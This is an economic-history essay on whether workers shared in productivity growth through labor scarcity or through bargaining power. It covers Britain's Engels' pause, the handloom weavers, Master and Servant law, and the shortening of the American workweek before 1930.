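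The threat effect, in which nonunion firms raise pay to keep unions out, is also hard to tell from ordinary competition for workers. A nonunion firm that matches union wages may just be trying to keep its staff, and employers such as Henry Ford raised pay partly to stop workers from quitting. Other firms spend money on fighting unions instead of raising pay.

### What a law can do that a union can't

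A law can cover everyone, including people in workplaces too small or scattered to organize. It also binds all competitors at once, so an employer who would accept a shorter day doesn't have to fear a rival who runs longer shifts. But a minimum wage set in dollars stays the same while productivity grows, and it does little for people who already earn more. A union can negotiate for a share of the gain each time its contract expires.

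Laws also depend on workers' political power. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers without votes or organizations had little hope of winning laws that employers opposed. Unions often organize the voters who support such laws, so unions and laws are hard to separate. But a law can outlast the movement behind it, and can protect workers who would lose a strike.

Some laws help workers by making it easier to leave a job. Migrant workers in the United Arab Emirates could not easily change jobs even when their contracts ended, which gave employers a strong hold over them. Caldwell and colleagues report that e rose from 1 to 2.5 after a reform made moving easier. By the formula, that would raise pay from 50 to 71 percent of added output. This case supports both views, since competition raised workers' power but only after a change in the law allowed it.

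### Do unions only take from other workers?

Critics say that union members gain at the expense of other workers. If a union raises pay in its trade, employers there hire fewer people. Those who can't get jobs there look for work in nonunion trades and drive wages down, so workers as a group may gain nothing.

The main argument rests on monopsony, an employer's power to set wages. Suppose a firm pays $20 and turns away anyone who adds less than $25 in value, because hiring one more person means a raise for everybody. If a contract or a minimum wage sets everyone's pay at $22, the next worker costs the firm only $22, so it gains by hiring someone who adds $23. Pay and employment both rise, though a floor above $25 would reduce employment.

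Evidence on minimum wages mostly shows small job losses. In the typical study, a 10 percent rise in the pay of affected workers reduces their employment by about 1.3 percent. Caldwell and colleagues warn that these small losses don't prove that monopsony, employers' power to hold down wages, is the reason, because employers pass nearly all of the higher cost on to customers. Many of those customers are workers, so critics are partly right that workers bear the cost.

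Research on unions gives this case some support. Norwegian unions raise pay more where workers have fewer employers to choose from, which is consistent with unions recovering money that weak competition had let employers keep. When American hospitals merged, pay growth slowed, especially where unions were weak.

Unions and employers can also bargain over jobs directly. *Wage bargaining and employment revisited* (Haake, 2022) traces this idea to Ian McDonald and Robert Solow, who applied Nash's bargaining method to pay and employment together in 1981. Both sides can do better by agreeing on more jobs than the employer would choose at the union wage. This only helps where contracts cover staffing.

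The objection is strongest where employers face tough competition and have little extra profit to share, so a union's gains must lead to higher prices or fewer jobs. Shorter hours can also come with fewer jobs. In the model that *Employment and Hours of Work* uses to explain why Europeans work less than Americans, giving workers more bargaining power shortens the workweek but also raises unemployment.

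### What the view predicts

If workers need power to share in growth, pay and hours should differ between places where productivity grows at similar rates but workers have different amounts of power. Wages should follow output more closely where workers can strike legally and employers can't easily replace them. Nonunion workers should do better near strong unions, and lose ground when those unions weaken, even if productivity keeps growing. The workweek should shorten soon after successful strikes or new laws, including in trades where wages have barely risen. Wages should lag well behind output where productivity grows fast but workers can neither strike nor vote and many people are looking for jobs.

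## Why wages lagged behind output in Britain's first factories

In early nineteenth-century Britain, productivity was growing, but few workers could vote, Parliament had banned unions, and a fast-growing population needed work. On most estimates, wages lagged behind output for decades, as the second view predicts. But wages began to rise before most workers had a union or a vote, which counts against the view that workers need one or the other to share in growth.

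### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, soon to be Karl Marx's co-author, described English industrialists "who grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. According to Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage 123 percent. Allen's yearly growth rates show when the pause was deepest:

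| Period | Output per worker (% a year) | Real wage (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

On these figures, labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. The share going to profits rose from 20 percent to over 40.

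In Allen's model, employers pay workers what the last worker hired adds to output, as the growth view assumes. Wages stagnate in the model because that amount stagnates, not because workers have weak bargaining power.

His explanation depends on how hard it was to substitute capital and labor for each other. He estimates that if labor had become 10 percent more expensive relative to capital in 1810, employers would have used only about 2 percent more capital per worker. Most trades had few machines to choose from, and each new job in a growing city also needed housing and roads. In a town with 100 workers and just enough workshops and houses for them, a new method might let each worker do the work of two, but only with twice the equipment. The town would then have the equivalent of 200 workers but workshops for only 100. Workshop owners would earn more because workshops were scarce, and workers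 would gain little until someone built more.

Workers could not fund the investment because on average they saved nothing, according to household budgets from the period. Capitalists saved about 20 percent of their profits, and landowners about 14 percent of their rents. As income shifted toward profits, investment therefore rose from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century, capital was growing as fast as the economy's need for it, and wages began to rise with output.

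Allen also ran the model without population growth. In that run, wages stayed close to output because the country didn't have to equip and house so many extra people. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose. He concludes that population growth was necessary for the pause in wage growth but not enough on its own to cause it.

Allen's model matches the timing well. He set it up using income shares from only 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the movements between those dates and, less exactly, the pattern up to 1913. But it can't be used to test whether employers' power mattered, because it assumes they had none. If employers had been paying workers less than the value they added, the resulting fall in labor's share would appear in the model as an effect of technology and scarce capital.

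### The dispute over wages

The 12 percent figure comes from the price and wage indexes in Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, and other series give very different answers. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, set several of them against newer estimates of national output:

| Measure | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
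| Real wage, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, newer estimates | 38% |

On Feinstein's series workers received a small part of the gain, and on Clark's their pay grew faster than output.

Feinstein and Clark have similar figures for money wages. Their estimates of real wages differ mostly because of prices, especially after 1815. Acemoglu and Johnson trace much of the difference to bread. Feinstein assumed that working families spent about 30 percent of their budget on bread and flour, while Clark's 2005 index used 18.5 percent. If the price of bread doubles, the cost of living rises about 30 percent in Feinstein's index and 18.5 percent in Clark's. Clark's lower figure relied partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. He later raised it to around 30 percent but kept other food prices that Allen had criticized.

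In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen combined what he considered the better parts of Clark's and Feinstein's indices, and the result was close to Feinstein's. As one check, he calculated how much wheat the country would have eaten if each budget were right. Clark's 2005 figure implied far less wheat than was available and Feinstein's implied too much, so Allen settled on a budget share of 28.5 percent. Even Clark's index shows a pause, though a milder one, and all three show stagnant real wages until about 1815.

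Most series infer a year's income from a day's pay without knowing how many days people worked. A man on 2 shillings a day earns £25 in a year of 250 days and £30 in a year of 300. Weisdorf and Humphries, in *Unreal Wages?*, avoid the problem by using the pay of men hired by the year. They conclude that older estimates put the working year in the industrial revolution too low, and so understate incomes.

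That is good evidence about income but weaker evidence about whether productivity gains reached workers' pay. If people earned more only by working more days, their hourly pay did not rise. Longer hours also raise output per worker, as Allen acknowledges, so hourly productivity grew more slowly than his figures suggest.

Estimates of wage growth also depend on whose pay historians count. Men on yearly contracts had steady work, but many others did not. Feinstein also adjusted workers' earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Between 1770 and 1833, a measure based on farm wages that Acemoglu and Johnson cite rose only 8 percent using Allen's prices, while Feinstein's economy-wide wages rose 21 percent.

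Crafts raises a different objection, that the gap between wages and output depends on which prices are used to adjust wages, as in the dispute over American pay after 1973. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose 44 percent. Wages rose 27 percent when adjusted for the cost of living, but 40 percent when adjusted for the price of British output. By 1850, wages on the second measure had risen more than output per worker.

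Wages lagged behind output partly because British exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper. The price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by almost half between 1801 and 1840. Foreign customers therefore received part of the gain from British machines, while British workers still spent much of their pay on food.

On Crafts's figures, labor's share of income fell from 61 percent in 1770 to about 56 percent in 1800, then recovered to 59 percent by 1840. Profits' share rose from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but landowners' share fell by almost as much, which Crafts calls a shift from the old rich to the new rich.

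Allen had anticipated the point about prices. He used older estimates of national income at the prices of the time and found that labor's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But in 2019 he used social tables, contemporaries' estimates of the size and income of each class, and found that labor's share was 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. A large fall in labor's share between 1800 and 1840 now looks doubtful. The slow growth in what wages could buy is better supported, although Clark still disputes it.

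If Crafts is right, the main puzzle is why productivity grew so slowly. He estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, nearly half a century after James Watt patented his engine. He also thinks slow wage growth was a fairly good result given how fast the population was growing, since in earlier centuries the same increase would have cut real wages by about a quarter. He concludes that this period is a poor precedent for AI sharply reducing labor's share of income.

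Workers' lack of political power could still have hurt them through prices. Until 1846 the Corn Laws kept grain expensive by restricting imports, and landowners dominated the Parliament that passed them. Allen thinks the laws had only a minor influence on the pause in wages, because his model reproduces it without them.

### The handloom weavers

Wages in some trades also moved differently from the average. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours. Acemoglu and Johnson report that machines had cut this to about 300 hours by 1795. Weavers still worked by hand, so cheap yarn greatly increased demand for them. Many former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could be done at home. Crafts reports that weavers' average weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, and that the best-paid earned as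 much as 480.

This was much as the growth view would predict. Employers needed more weavers than they could easily find, and pay more than tripled.

The statistician George Henry Wood compiled the main figures for what happened next, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Handloom weavers' weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | no figure |
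| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 240 pence |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 99 pence |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 75 pence |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | no figure |

Power looms, which usually get the blame for the collapse in handloom weavers' pay, can't be the whole explanation for the fall before 1820. In that year factories employed only 11,000 weavers, while 240,000 worked by hand. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton, Lancashire, were already falling soon after 1800, when there were hardly any power looms. The number of handloom weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, even as their pay fell by more than half. The trade was open to anyone and had become overcrowded, and power looms then removed any chance of recovery.

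By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six weaving at home could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833. After loom repairs, rent and similar costs, less than 8 of those 12 shillings remained for food, clothing and everything else. Weavers tried to make up the difference by working longer, up to 14 or 16 hours a day.

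Many weavers stayed in their trade because they had few better options. Until the 1820s the factories did not hire enough people to absorb them, and many of those hired were women and children, whom owners could pay less and control more easily. Contemporary sources also describe an agreement among local factory owners not to hire anyone who had quit another mill. Some weavers valued their independence too much to accept factory discipline, even when the factory paid more.

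Factory workers are harder for the growth view to explain because they were using the new machines. Their pay was about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820, while its purchasing power fell by about 10 percent. Purchasing power then rose little until about 1850. Meanwhile, successful owners made large profits. Defenders of the growth view can answer that mills did not have to pay much more than other employers because factory jobs needed little training, and that competition passed much of the gain to people who bought cloth. This is plausible, since cotton clothing did get cheaper, but it doesn't explain why the best firms' profits lasted. Some owners also agreed not to hire each other's workers, avoiding the competition this argument depends on.

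Weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for help. Their anger fed into a movement for political reform, and in August 1819 cavalry charged a crowd of about 60,000 in Manchester. Up to 18 people died, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. Parliament investigated the weavers' complaints at length but never set a minimum rate for cotton weaving. A union or a legal minimum might have slowed the fall in pay before 1820, perhaps by keeping newcomers out. It is much harder to see how either could have saved the trade after that, when a boy with two machines could do the work of many weavers.

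### When quitting was a crime

The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to demand higher pay or shorter hours. The 1800 act also banned agreements among employers to cut wages, but the government did not enforce that part. Workers organized anyway, sometimes in secret, and Lancashire's cotton spinners held large strikes in 1810 and 1818. Parliament repealed the acts in 1824, but after a wave of strikes it passed a new law in 1825 that let unions bargain over pay and hours while punishing many strike tactics.

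Master and Servant law lasted much longer and directly affected workers who had never joined a union. It made breaking an employment contract a crime for the worker, who could go to prison for quitting early, while an employer who broke the contract usually faced only a civil claim. In the web appendix to *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013), Naidu and Yuchtman trace the law to medieval and Tudor rules that applied most clearly to farm workers. Later acts, including one in 1823, extended it to the new industries. From the late 1850s until Parliament ended the criminal penalties in 1875, England and Wales had about 10,000 prosecutions a year.

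Naidu and Yuchtman found that employers used the law to prosecute more workers when higher prices for textiles, iron or coal increased demand for labour in the districts producing them. The likely reason is that in a boom, other employers offered more money, workers tried to leave before their contracts ended, and their employers took them to court. So employers were competing for scarce workers, as in the growth view, but the law let them stop workers from taking better offers.

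After 1875, wages rose more in counties where there had been more prosecutions, and wages there also responded more strongly to later booms. This is some of the best evidence that the law had been holding pay down, because it compares places within one country before and after the same reform. But Parliament also legalized peaceful picketing in 1875, which makes the effect of repeal harder to isolate.

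Naidu and Yuchtman think the law also benefited workers by making steadier pay possible. A miner might agree to work all year for 20 shillings a week, when other mines pay 26 in a boom and 16 in a slump. He gives up 6 shillings a week in good times for 4 extra in bad times, which may be a sensible trade for someone with no savings. But the employer will only offer steady pay if the miner can't leave as soon as the boom comes, and the threat of prison made his promise to stay believable. On this reading the law made pay lower on average but less volatile, so its repeal helped workers less than the rise in wages suggests.

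Other economists have since reproduced the published results, but the results held up in only about half of their further checks. They changed when the economists compared these prosecutions with other kinds or allowed for yearly changes specific to each region.

### What raised pay after the 1830s

Historians broadly agree that real wages were growing steadily from the mid or late 1830s. Parliament did not give the vote to large numbers of urban working men until 1867, and unions did not gain secure legal status until 1871. Even in the late 1880s, fewer than one in ten British workers belonged to a union. Quitting before a contract ended was a crime until 1875. Pay had therefore been rising for about thirty years before most workers had the kinds of power the second view emphasizes.

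Estimates differ on how well wages kept up with output in those years. In Crafts's figures, output per worker grew 0.92 percent a year from 1830 to 1860, and wages adjusted for the cost of living grew 1.01 percent. This fits the growth view, since pay kept pace with output without a mass union movement. In Allen's figures, wages still lagged until 1860, then grew faster than output until 1900, while unions and the vote were spreading. This fits the second view, but cheap American grain imports also raised what British wages could buy after 1870, whether or not workers had won a larger share from employers.

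Allen's explanation, that investment had caught up, fits the timing of the upturn best. Acemoglu and Johnson emphasize new kinds of work, which they say became important with the railways in the 1830s and widespread only after about 1850. Crafts sees them earlier. Between 1798 and 1846, families in lower-middle-class occupations increased from 253,000 to 649,000, or from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families. Investment and new work are hard to separate, since building a railway took a great deal of capital and also created new kinds of jobs.

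Emigration probably also helped. Millions left for North America and Australasia, which made labor scarcer at home and gave those who stayed better alternatives to their current jobs. Allen considers emigration and cheap grain secondary because his model leaves them out and still predicts rising wages. But the model fits less well after 1860, which he attributes to Britain's growing openness to trade and migration, so his evidence that they were secondary is weaker for those years.

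Defenders of the second view can reasonably answer the problem of timing by pointing out that workers can have some power without mass union membership or the vote. Skilled trades had unions well before 1867, and employers elsewhere may have raised pay to keep unions out. Chartism, the mass campaign for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s, frightened governments, and a law of 1833 had already sent inspectors into textile mills to enforce limits on children's hours. But counting these kinds of power makes the view harder to test, because almost any rise in pay can be credited to some form of pressure. Its defenders also have to explain why pay stagnated between 1815 and 1830, when protest was intense, and rose later.

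On balance, Britain's record counts against the claim that workers get nothing from growth until they have unions or votes. It better supports the weaker claim that employers used the law to hold pay below what open competition would have produced. It is unknown how far below they held it, or how much unions contributed to the later rise in pay.

Better evidence would come from comparing the same trade in different towns between about 1840 and 1867, using records of pay, days worked and the prices of what each trade sold. If wages rose as fast in towns without a union as in towns with one, and unions weren't also influencing pay in the towns without them, scarce labor would be the better explanation. If wages rose quickly only where workers were organized, or where many mills competed for them and the courts rarely punished quitting, the comparison would give a clearer idea of how much employers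 had been able to withhold.

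## What shortened the American workweek before 1930

U.S. records allow some comparisons that British records don't. The Census of Manufactures reported factory hours by industry from 1909 and by city from 1914, just before hours began to fall unusually fast. Economists can therefore check whether hours fell most where pay rose, where immigrants stopped arriving or where unions grew. Scarce labor explains more of the fall in manufacturing as a whole than unions do, but the evidence for unions is stronger in coal mining.

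### From 69 hours to 51

In 1830 a factory worker's week was about 69 hours, or eleven and a half hours a day with Sundays off. It was down to 60 hours by 1890 and 51 by 1919. Whaples brings together the main estimates of average weekly hours in manufacturing:

| Year | Aldrich report | Weeks report | Census, scheduled hours | Ethel Jones, hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | | 69.1 | | |
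| 1840 | 68.4 | 67.1 | | |
| 1850 | 69.0 | 65.5 | | |
| 1860 | 66.0 | 62.0 | | |
| 1870 | 63.0 | 61.1 | | |
| 1880 | 61.8 | 60.7 | | |
| 1890 | 60.0 | | | |
| 1899–1900 | | | 59.6 | 55.0 |
| 1909 | | | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| 1914 | | | 55.5 | 50.1 |
| 1919 | | | 51.2 | 46.1 |
| 1923–24 | | | 51.1 | 48.8 |
| 1929 | | | 50.6 | 48.0 |

The first two series come from federal surveys that asked firms about their own past. Joseph Weeks ran one for the 1880 census, and Carroll Wright prepared the other in 1893 for a Senate committee chaired by Nelson Aldrich. Both include only firms that had survived, and they cover fewer firms in earlier years. Their estimates of the 1860 workweek differ by four hours. In Weeks's figures, most of the fall in hours came before the Civil War, while in Aldrich's, all of it came after 1850, so linking the early decline to the wages or strikes of a particular decade is risky.

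The twentieth-century series differ because the census recorded the hours that factories normally scheduled, while Jones estimated the hours people actually worked, which were shorter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1946) put the average factory week in 1914 at 55.1 scheduled hours and 49.4 hours worked. Between 1914 and 1919, scheduled hours fell by more than four a week, while hours worked fell by three in the Bureau's figures and four in Jones's.

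None of these series covers farms, where most Americans worked before the Civil War. Farm hours probably rose in the first half of the nineteenth century. Whaples cites an estimate that yearly hours across the economy rose about 10 percent between 1800 and 1900, as people moved off the land into jobs with less seasonal idleness. The century's long decline was therefore in factory hours, and many of the people who moved into factories may not have gained free time.

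### Ten hours a day without an effective law

In *How Long Was the Workday in 1880?*, Jeremy Atack and Fred Bateman found from the original 1880 census returns that the average factory day was almost exactly ten hours. Historians had thought the ten-hour day arrived nearly a decade later.

By 1880 workers had little legal help in shortening their hours. New Hampshire had passed a ten-hour law in 1847, but it allowed longer days if the worker agreed to them by contract, and many employers made workers sign or lose their jobs. Other states copied the loophole. Massachusetts passed the first enforceable law in 1874, but it covered only women and did not take full effect until 1879. Strikes over hours were also rare. Only seven of the 762 strikes that Weeks documented for 1880 involved demands for a shorter day.

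Atack, Bateman and Margo (2000), in *Productivity in Manufacturing and the Length of the Working Day*, compared about 7,300 factories in the 1880 census. Factories with a 10 percent shorter day produced only about 2.8 percent less, probably because workers were less tired, and paid each worker about 3.7 percent less per year.

Suppose a factory adds $100 a day to the value of its materials and pays $66 of that in wages, the average of the estimates in the paper. If it cuts the day from ten hours to nine, it loses about $2.80 of output and saves about $2.40 in wages. Lower wear on machines could cover the 40-cent difference. The typical employer therefore had little reason to shorten or lengthen the day. Atack and colleagues conclude that, without effective laws or strikes, only a shift in technology or in what workers would accept could have changed its length.

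This is good evidence that employers chose a workday that suited them, but weaker evidence that competition protected workers. An employer with the power to hold down pay would also have picked the most profitable workday, so the same calculation could balance with or without competition. The results also come from comparing different factories at one date, and those with shorter workdays may have employed different kinds of workers.

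Atack and colleagues also tested the effect of the early laws. Factories that employed many women did not have measurably shorter days in states with hours laws for women, and the laws for children had no measurable effect either. The test is rough because it can't account for other differences between states. But the result is what we would expect given the loopholes, and the laws don't seem to explain why the workweek fell by some eight hours between 1830 and 1880.

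### The strikes of 1886 and 1890

The largest early attempt to win the eight-hour day by striking began on May 1, 1886. A small federation of unions had called on workers to work no more than eight hours a day from that date. The federation had little strength, but the Knights of Labor, a fast-growing union open to unskilled workers, took in many new members who wanted to join the movement.

Terence Powderly, who led the Knights, tried to stop the strike. He thought workers put up with long hours because their pay was low, and would want a shorter day only if they kept their daily pay. Economists who credit growth for shorter hours make much the same argument. Some strikers demanded ten hours' pay for eight hours' work, while others would settle for eight hours' pay.

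In the 1880 estimates, whether an employer gained or lost from an eight-hour day depended on whether pay fell with hours. The shorter day would reduce the example factory's output by about $6. If workers took a proportional pay cut, they would lose $13, a fifth of their wages, and the employer would come out ahead. If they kept their full pay, the employer would lose the $6, about a sixth of the $34 left after wages. Few workers or employers wanted to accept such a loss.

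The strikes shortened the week for about 200,000 workers, especially in New York City and Cincinnati. Then a bomb at an eight-hour rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square killed policemen, and the public turned against the movement.

The American Federation of Labor, made up mostly of craft unions, tried a narrower plan. Each year it would choose one trade, build up a strike fund and take on that trade's employers. The carpenters went first in 1890, and nearly 100,000 workers won the eight-hour day. The miners were to follow but, according to *Economic essays*, failed at the last moment, which discouraged the other unions. By 1907 the Federation's president could list more than two dozen crafts with an eight-hour day, mostly in building, printing and mining. The printers' union had just spent $4 million to win its eight-hour day.

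Printers' workweeks had become much shorter since the mid-nineteenth century. In 1851, the newspaper compositors' union in New York City had itself recommended a week of six twelve-hour days, according to Wolman's *Hours of Work in American Industry* (1938).

These gains hardly show up in the average manufacturing workweek, which was 60.0 hours in 1890 and 59.6 in 1899. Construction, where the carpenters' union was strong, had a workweek of about 50 hours in 1900, nine hours shorter than manufacturing's. But many building workers were skilled and well paid, and Dora Costa found in *The Wage and the Length of the Work Day* that the best-paid workers of the 1890s worked fewer hours than the worst paid, even within the same industry or occupation. By 1991 the best paid worked the longest days.

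Costa's finding favors the income effect, since people who earned more seem to have taken some of their extra earnings as free time. But the unionized crafts also paid well, so strong unions could explain part of the pattern. As pay rose over time, hours fell only modestly. Pencavel (2023), in *The Declining Growth in the Well-Being of the Average American Manufacturing Production Worker*, estimates that real hourly pay in manufacturing grew 1.64 percent a year from 1857 to 1897, or about 90 percent in total. Over roughly the same years the workweek fell 4 to 10 percent, depending on whether the starting figure comes from the Weeks report or the Aldrich report. Each 1 percent rise in pay therefore went with a 0.06 to 0.16 percent fall in hours.

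### Why hours fell so fast during the First World War

Between 1914 and 1919 the scheduled week fell from 55.5 hours to 51.3, a bigger drop than in the previous fifteen years. Real wages rose about 18 percent, so each 1 percent rise in pay went with a fall of nearly half a percent in hours, at least three times as much as before. Something besides higher pay must have helped shorten the week, or workers had come to want free time much more.

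Whaples (1990), in *Winning the Eight-Hour Day, 1909–1919*, is the most thorough attempt to find out what it was. He used data on 274 cities and 118 industries, and related changes in their average workweek to wages, unions, strikes, laws, immigration, the use of electricity and much else. Applied to the total fall of about 4.2 hours, his results come out as follows:

| Cause | Share of the fall, 1914–1919 | Hours a week |
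|---|---|---|
| Rapid economic growth | about a half | 2.1 |
| Lower immigration | about a fifth | 0.8 |
| Growth of unions | about a seventh | 0.6 |
| Everything else, including electricity and laws | the remainder | 0.7 |

Immigration affected the workweek because new arrivals, particularly those from Eastern Europe, were more willing than other workers to work long hours. About 1.2 million immigrants came in 1914 but only about 110,000 in 1918, so employers who had relied on them had to attract workers who had other options.

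Buying electricity from outside made it less expensive for factories to shorten the workday. A factory with its own steam engine had to pay for the engine however few hours it ran, so a long day spread that cost over more output. The result for electricity is less secure than the others, because it loses statistical significance when small industries and cities count as much as large ones.

State laws limiting working hours had an uneven effect. In Fall River, a Massachusetts textile city, 90 percent of workers were scheduled for exactly 54 hours a week in 1914, the legal limit for women. By 1919 the limit was 48 hours, and 97 percent worked exactly that. The law clearly set the schedule there, for men as well as women. Across cities, though, Whaples found that state limits made little difference to average hours once he allowed for other influences. He suspects that legislatures often acted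 after economic forces had shortened the week.

### Can higher wages explain half of the fall?

Whaples attributes about half the fall in hours to an expansion that "pushed up real wages by more than 18 percent", which would suggest that workers took part of their raise as free time, but his own comparison of cities doesn't support an effect that large. In cities where wages were 1 percent higher, hours were only 0.05 to 0.13 percent shorter. At that rate, an 18 percent raise would shorten a 55.5-hour week by 0.5 to 1.3 hours, compared with the 2.1 hours that make up half the fall.

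In his dissertation, *The shortening of the American work week* (1990), he credits the eight-hour day mainly to a tight labor market, by which he means the combination of rising wages, growing manufacturing employment and the loss of immigrant labor. The "half" in his later account therefore probably includes the effect of factories hiring many new people as well as the effect of higher pay.

Atack and colleagues describe how competition for workers could bring them shorter hours as well as higher pay. In their account, when factories expanded and immigration stopped, the last person an employer needed to hire would no longer accept a ten-hour day, even for more money. The employer had to offer a shorter day, and because nearly everyone in a plant worked the same schedule, the existing workers got it too.

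Some estimates imply that rising wages alone could explain the wartime fall in hours. Pencavel's earlier estimate for American manufacturing between 1890 and 1930, that hours fell 0.27 percent for each 1 percent rise in pay, would explain about 2.5 of the lost hours. But that period includes the war, and the estimate attributes to wages the effects of anything else that was shortening the week at the same time, so it can't be used to show that wages caused the wartime fall.

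Consumer prices rose 72 percent between 1914 and 1919, so money wages must have roughly doubled to give a real raise of 18 percent. A modest error in either the price or the wage figure would change the real raise a good deal.

### Unions in a tight labor market

Whaples attributes a seventh of the fall in the workweek to unions, but that estimate could be too low or too high. It could be too low because he had union membership by industry and strikes by city and couldn't combine them, so he couldn't measure what happened where a strong union also struck. He also couldn't count employers who shortened the day to keep a union out. But he points out that unions and strikes may have grown because labor was scarce and the government was friendly to them, in which case part of that seventh should be credited to the war economy.

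The federal government wanted uninterrupted production, so it gave unions more support than ever before. In 1916 Congress gave railroad workers a basic eight-hour day to head off a national strike. During World War I the National War Labor Board, which settled disputes, usually awarded a basic eight-hour day to workers who asked for it. Its awards covered about 600,000 workers, and Whaples estimates that they explain only about 3.4 percent of the total fall in manufacturing hours, or less than ten minutes a week.

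Workers with a "basic" eight-hour day sometimes worked longer, with time and a half starting at the ninth hour. Many employers complained that the campaign for shorter hours was really a campaign for higher pay, and they were partly right, since workers were generally willing to stay on at the higher rate. Part of the fall in scheduled hours was therefore a raise for people who kept working long days.

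After World War I, unions shrank. Employers made new hires promise never to join one, and set up company-run committees to replace them. Scheduled hours still stayed at about 51 a week and had fallen slightly by 1929, which suggests that union strength had not been holding the workweek down. Jones's figures show that hours actually worked rose from 46.1 in 1919 to 48.8 in 1924, but remained below the 1914 level. Employers may have kept the shorter schedule because workers had come to expect it, or because it suited the employers themselves. Whaples found that hours had fallen by a larger percentage where the week had been over 60 hours, which suggests that some employers were cutting hours in which tired workers produced little.

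During the Second World War, labor was scarce again and unions were far larger, yet the average factory week rose from about 38 hours in 1940 to 44 in 1944. Scarce labor gives workers a stronger position, but it doesn't automatically shorten the week. How they use that position seems to depend partly on how long they already work. People working 55 hours a week had used it to get shorter days, while those working 38 mostly took the overtime.

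 The census figures can't separate a union that won because jobs were plentiful from one that would have won anyway.

Most specialists share Whaples's view of the main cause. Whaples (1995), in *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians?*, reports on a questionnaire that he sent to 178 members of the Economic History Association, of whom 48 percent replied. He asked whether the workweek in manufacturing had fallen before the Depression primarily because of economic growth and higher wages, and separately whether it had fallen primarily because of unions:

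| | Agree | Agree with provisos | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and wages, economists | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| Growth and wages, historians | 63% | 19% | 19% |
| Unions, economists | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| Unions, historians | 6% | 32% | 62% |

The percentages agreeing with the two questions add up to more than 100, so some people must have agreed with both, presumably with provisos. The survey is a fair guide to professional opinion in the 1990s, but it adds little evidence on why the workweek shortened. Only about 70 people answered each question, and the work Whaples cited on the subject was his own article on the eight-hour day.

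### Ford and U.S. Steel

In January 1914 Henry Ford cut the shift at his car plant near Detroit from nine hours to eight and offered $5 a day, about twice the going rate, to workers who met his conditions. His workers had no union, but many quit because they couldn't stand the new assembly line, and in 1913 Ford had hired between three and four people for every job in the plant. Turnover dropped sharply after the change.

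Fear of unions may also have played a part, since the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, had been organizing in Detroit in 1913, but turnover is the better-documented reason. Competition for scarce workers can't explain the whole offer, though, because thousands of people lined up outside the gates for the jobs, far more than Ford needed. He was paying for workers who would stay and keep up with the line. He also got more use out of the plant by replacing two nine-hour shifts with three eight-hour shifts, which could run it around the clock.

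Henry Ford adopted the five-day week in 1926, when unions were weak, so fear of them is a less likely motive. He argued that people with more free time would buy more goods. Sales of his Model T were also falling, so a shorter week may have been a convenient way to make fewer cars. Other employers doubted his reasoning and said that cutting hours below about 48 a week no longer raised productivity, and few followed him. His company employed more than half of the roughly 400,000 Americans on a five-day week. Many of the others worked in trades where most workers were Jewish and wanted Saturdays off.

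U.S. Steel's move from a twelve-hour day to an eight-hour day in 1923 is harder to count as evidence for either side. Martha Shiells, an economic historian, argues that a shortage of immigrants explains the timing.

A blast furnace runs day and night, so the company could staff it with two crews working twelve hours or three crews working eight. Moving to eight hours required 50 percent more workers, which is a puzzling change to make if labor was scarce. Shiells's explanation works only if the men still available would refuse a twelve-hour job but take an eight-hour one, which is plausible for native-born workers with other choices. Harding's pressure and years of public criticism probably influenced the timing too. Workers got the shorter day without a union contract, but the labor market was probably not the only cause.

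### The coal mines

In 1900 soft-coal miners averaged about 43 hours a week and hard-coal miners 36, against nearly 60 in manufacturing. These averages are a poor guide to the length of a shift, because mines often closed for part of the week when orders were low and companies rarely recorded the hours of men they paid by the ton.

The union made a difference in the length of the shift itself. A long strike that began in July 1897 won the eight-hour day for soft-coal miners in Illinois. The country was still recovering from the depression of the 1890s and jobs were hard to find, so a tight labor market can't explain the victory. By 1902 more than 80 percent of Illinois miners belonged to the union, compared with about 20 percent in Pennsylvania's soft-coal fields.

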